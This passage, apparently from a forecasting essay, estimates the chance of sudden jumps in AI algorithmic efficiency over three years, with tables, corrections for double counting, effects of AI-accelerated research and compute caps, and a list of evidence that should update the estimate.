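4. **Delay.** Testing the idea at increasing scales and training a large model takes a year. Only discoveries in the first two years then count, provided that no company already has such a change in development. The chance that one takes effect within three years is 19% at the lower rate and 30% at the higher.
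5. **Combination.** A jump multiplies the smooth gain. The small chance of two jumps is left out.

The first three rows of the table show the result. The last two correct a double count, explained below.

| Forecast for three years | Median gain | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 243-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, 3-fold a year | 27 | 91 | 130 | 1% |
| Plus jumps, 11% a year | 34 | 200 | 480 | 9% |
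| Plus jumps, 18% a year | 40 | 340 | 930 | 13% |
| Jumps at 11%, baseline cut to 2.4-fold | 18 | 105 | 250 | 5% |
| Jumps at 18%, baseline cut to 2.1-fold | 13 | 113 | 310 | 6% |

A 243-fold gain equals five years of progress at the baseline rate. Adding jumps that occur at a rate of 11% a year makes a gain that large about nine times as likely. The median rises by less than three months' worth of progress, because in four out of five cases no jump takes effect in time, but the 95th percentile rises by more than a year's worth.

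The yearly chance is the least certain input, because one event in fourteen years is statistically compatible with anything from 0.4% to 34% a year. The delay also matters. At the lower rate, shortening the delay to six months raises the chance of a jump within the period from 19% to 24%, and lengthening it to two years lowers the chance to 10%.

The forecaster still has to convert efficiency into capability, and how big a jump looks depends on the measure. Cunningham and colleagues' slope implies that a tenfold efficiency gain adds 15 ECI points, about 13 months of progress at the recent rate for reasoning models. The slope from families of models gives 9 points, or 8 months. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a small error rate takes about 90 times the compute, if error follows the Chinchilla law. On that measure, a tenfold efficiency gain removes only about 30% of the remaining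 errors.

### Counting past jumps only once

The historical rate of efficiency gains, about threefold a year, already includes the transformer. A forecaster who adds future advances like the transformer on top of that rate counts the same kind of progress twice.

Forecasters can correct this by subtracting the average contribution of jumps from the baseline. The jump sizes above have an average natural log of 2.05, equivalent to a 7.7-fold gain. At 0.107 jumps a year, they contribute 0.22 a year on the log scale. Subtracting this from the baseline of ln 3, or 1.10, leaves 0.88, which is 2.4-fold a year. At the higher jump rate, the baseline falls to 2.1-fold a year.

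If past progress came partly in jumps, years without a jump should be slower than the long-run average. Correcting for this lowers the median below that of the smooth forecast, but the 95th percentile is still about twice the smooth forecast's or more.

How much to subtract from the baseline rate to account for the transformer depends on the data used to estimate that rate. A rate estimated only from improvements made after the transformer needs no correction, but one fitted to the years since 2012 may need a larger correction because the transformer's benefit kept growing with compute.

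A forecast of a sudden gain should estimate the size of the jump at the compute budget available when the new design arrives, and add any later growth separately.

### If AI does much of the searching

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance to an effect that large by November 2026. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

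In the worked forecast, searching 1.7 times as fast raises the lower estimate of the chance of a jump from 11% to 18% a year. If ordinary improvements also came 1.7 times as fast, efficiency would grow 6.5-fold a year, and the median gain over three years would be about 270-fold instead of 27-fold. Feedback from AI research therefore raises the median much more than it raises the chance of a jump, and a forecaster who expects strong feedback depends less on a jump to reach an extreme result.

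But small and large discoveries may not speed up equally. A program can quickly check whether new code runs faster, but testing an architecture properly takes expensive training runs. In METR's tests on the nanoGPT speedrun, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, AI agents found early improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026) raises the related problem that automated researchers with small experiment budgets may miss ideas that help only at large scale.

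Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven help of this kind to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two parts of training each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that part free, total efficiency only doubles. Progress might look explosive for a few months and then slow down until AI could improve the other part too. A forecaster could allow for this by using a smaller speed-up for jumps than for ordinary improvements, and by not assuming a short burst will last for years.

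AI might instead be best at the kind of broad search that people do badly, testing thousands of unusual designs and extrapolating from the few whose gains grow with scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even a system built to improve narrow scores could find a much more data-efficient way to learn, which would turn its narrow progress into broad progress.

### Limits on compute

Governments or companies might limit the size of training runs, or a shortage of power or money might. The concern about an overhang is that algorithms would keep improving under the limit, so capability would jump when the limit ended or someone broke it.

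The formula C = min(A, T) × T shows how this could happen. While T stays fixed, researchers can raise A without any visible effect, and developers get the benefit as soon as they have more compute. For a less extreme example, suppose a cap lasts five years while the available chips grow a thousandfold, and someone finds a design whose advantage grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's did over the LSTM. When the cap ends, the design's advantage is about 14 times larger than before. Combined with the extra chips, this is equivalent to increasing compute about 14,000-fold. On a log scale, the chips account for nearly three quarters of the jump, so the stored-up gain is mostly a hardware overhang.

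A cap could also prevent much of this progress, because designs that help only in large runs are harder to recognise when nobody may carry out large runs. Forethought argues that if most future gains depend on scale, a cap would be more effective than its supporters assumed. One treaty proposal would limit runs to 10²⁴ operations and, because efficiency has been tripling every year, also restrict research on algorithms. At that rate, five years of research would make a capped run 243 times as effective. If efficiency at fixed compute doubles only every 13 months, the figure is about 25, and the case for restricting research is weaker.

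Progress under a compute cap could still be faster than the historical record at fixed compute suggests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, people and AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that make small runs better, as university groups already do. Some of those methods would lose their value once the cap ended. Forethought, for example, cites evidence that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but hurts when it is plentiful.

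The reverse policy, letting training runs grow while slowing research on algorithms, risks a larger jump if someone later discovers a better algorithm. *AI 2040* proposes raising the largest runs from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 under such restrictions. Forethought doubts that people could avoid finding improvements that depend on scale, since even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM with today's training compute. A discovery that would raise efficiency 3-fold now might raise it 100-fold by the time someone made it.

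In the worked forecast, a cap on training runs should lower both the baseline and the yearly chance of a jump while it lasts. For the year the cap ends, the forecast should include a wider range of jump sizes, especially if chip production has continued. If the cap also limits the number of chips, much less additional computing power can go into training when it ends.

### Signs that should change the estimate

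The most useful new evidence would come from AI companies. Davidson asks them to publish the results of training new algorithms at the previous year's scale. Cunningham and colleagues want them to disclose the training compute for models released since 2024, efficiency measured at several scales, and how research spending is split among staff, experiments and running AI agents.

| Evidence | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
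|---|---|---|
| A new design tested at several budgets | Its gain over a well-tuned mixture of experts keeps growing up to the largest runs | Its gain stays level or shrinks |
| This year's algorithms at last year's compute | The gain is well above 3-fold | The gain is near 1.5-fold |
| Learning from less text | A tenfold saving at equal compute | Savings still take much more compute |
| Research effort per extra ECI point | Clearly above 15% | Stays at or below 9% |
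| AI agents searching for better algorithms | They keep finding improvements as spending grows | They still stall after a few thousand dollars |

The first and third rows bear more directly on a jump than the second and fourth, which mainly concern the smooth part of the forecast and feedback. If several companies adopted the same new design within a few months, that would be an early sign of a jump that outsiders could see. A lack of published breakthroughs is weaker evidence, since a company would have good reason to keep one secret.

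Faster progress alone is ambiguous evidence of a jump. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, one company may speed up because it has belatedly adopted a method that a rival already uses. A forecaster should look for capabilities beyond what the leading company had already achieved with similar compute.

Years without a jump should lower the estimate only slowly. If 2027 to 2029 pass without another change as large as the transformer, the one-case estimate falls from 11% a year to 9%. If one such change arrives in that time, the estimate rises to 15%.
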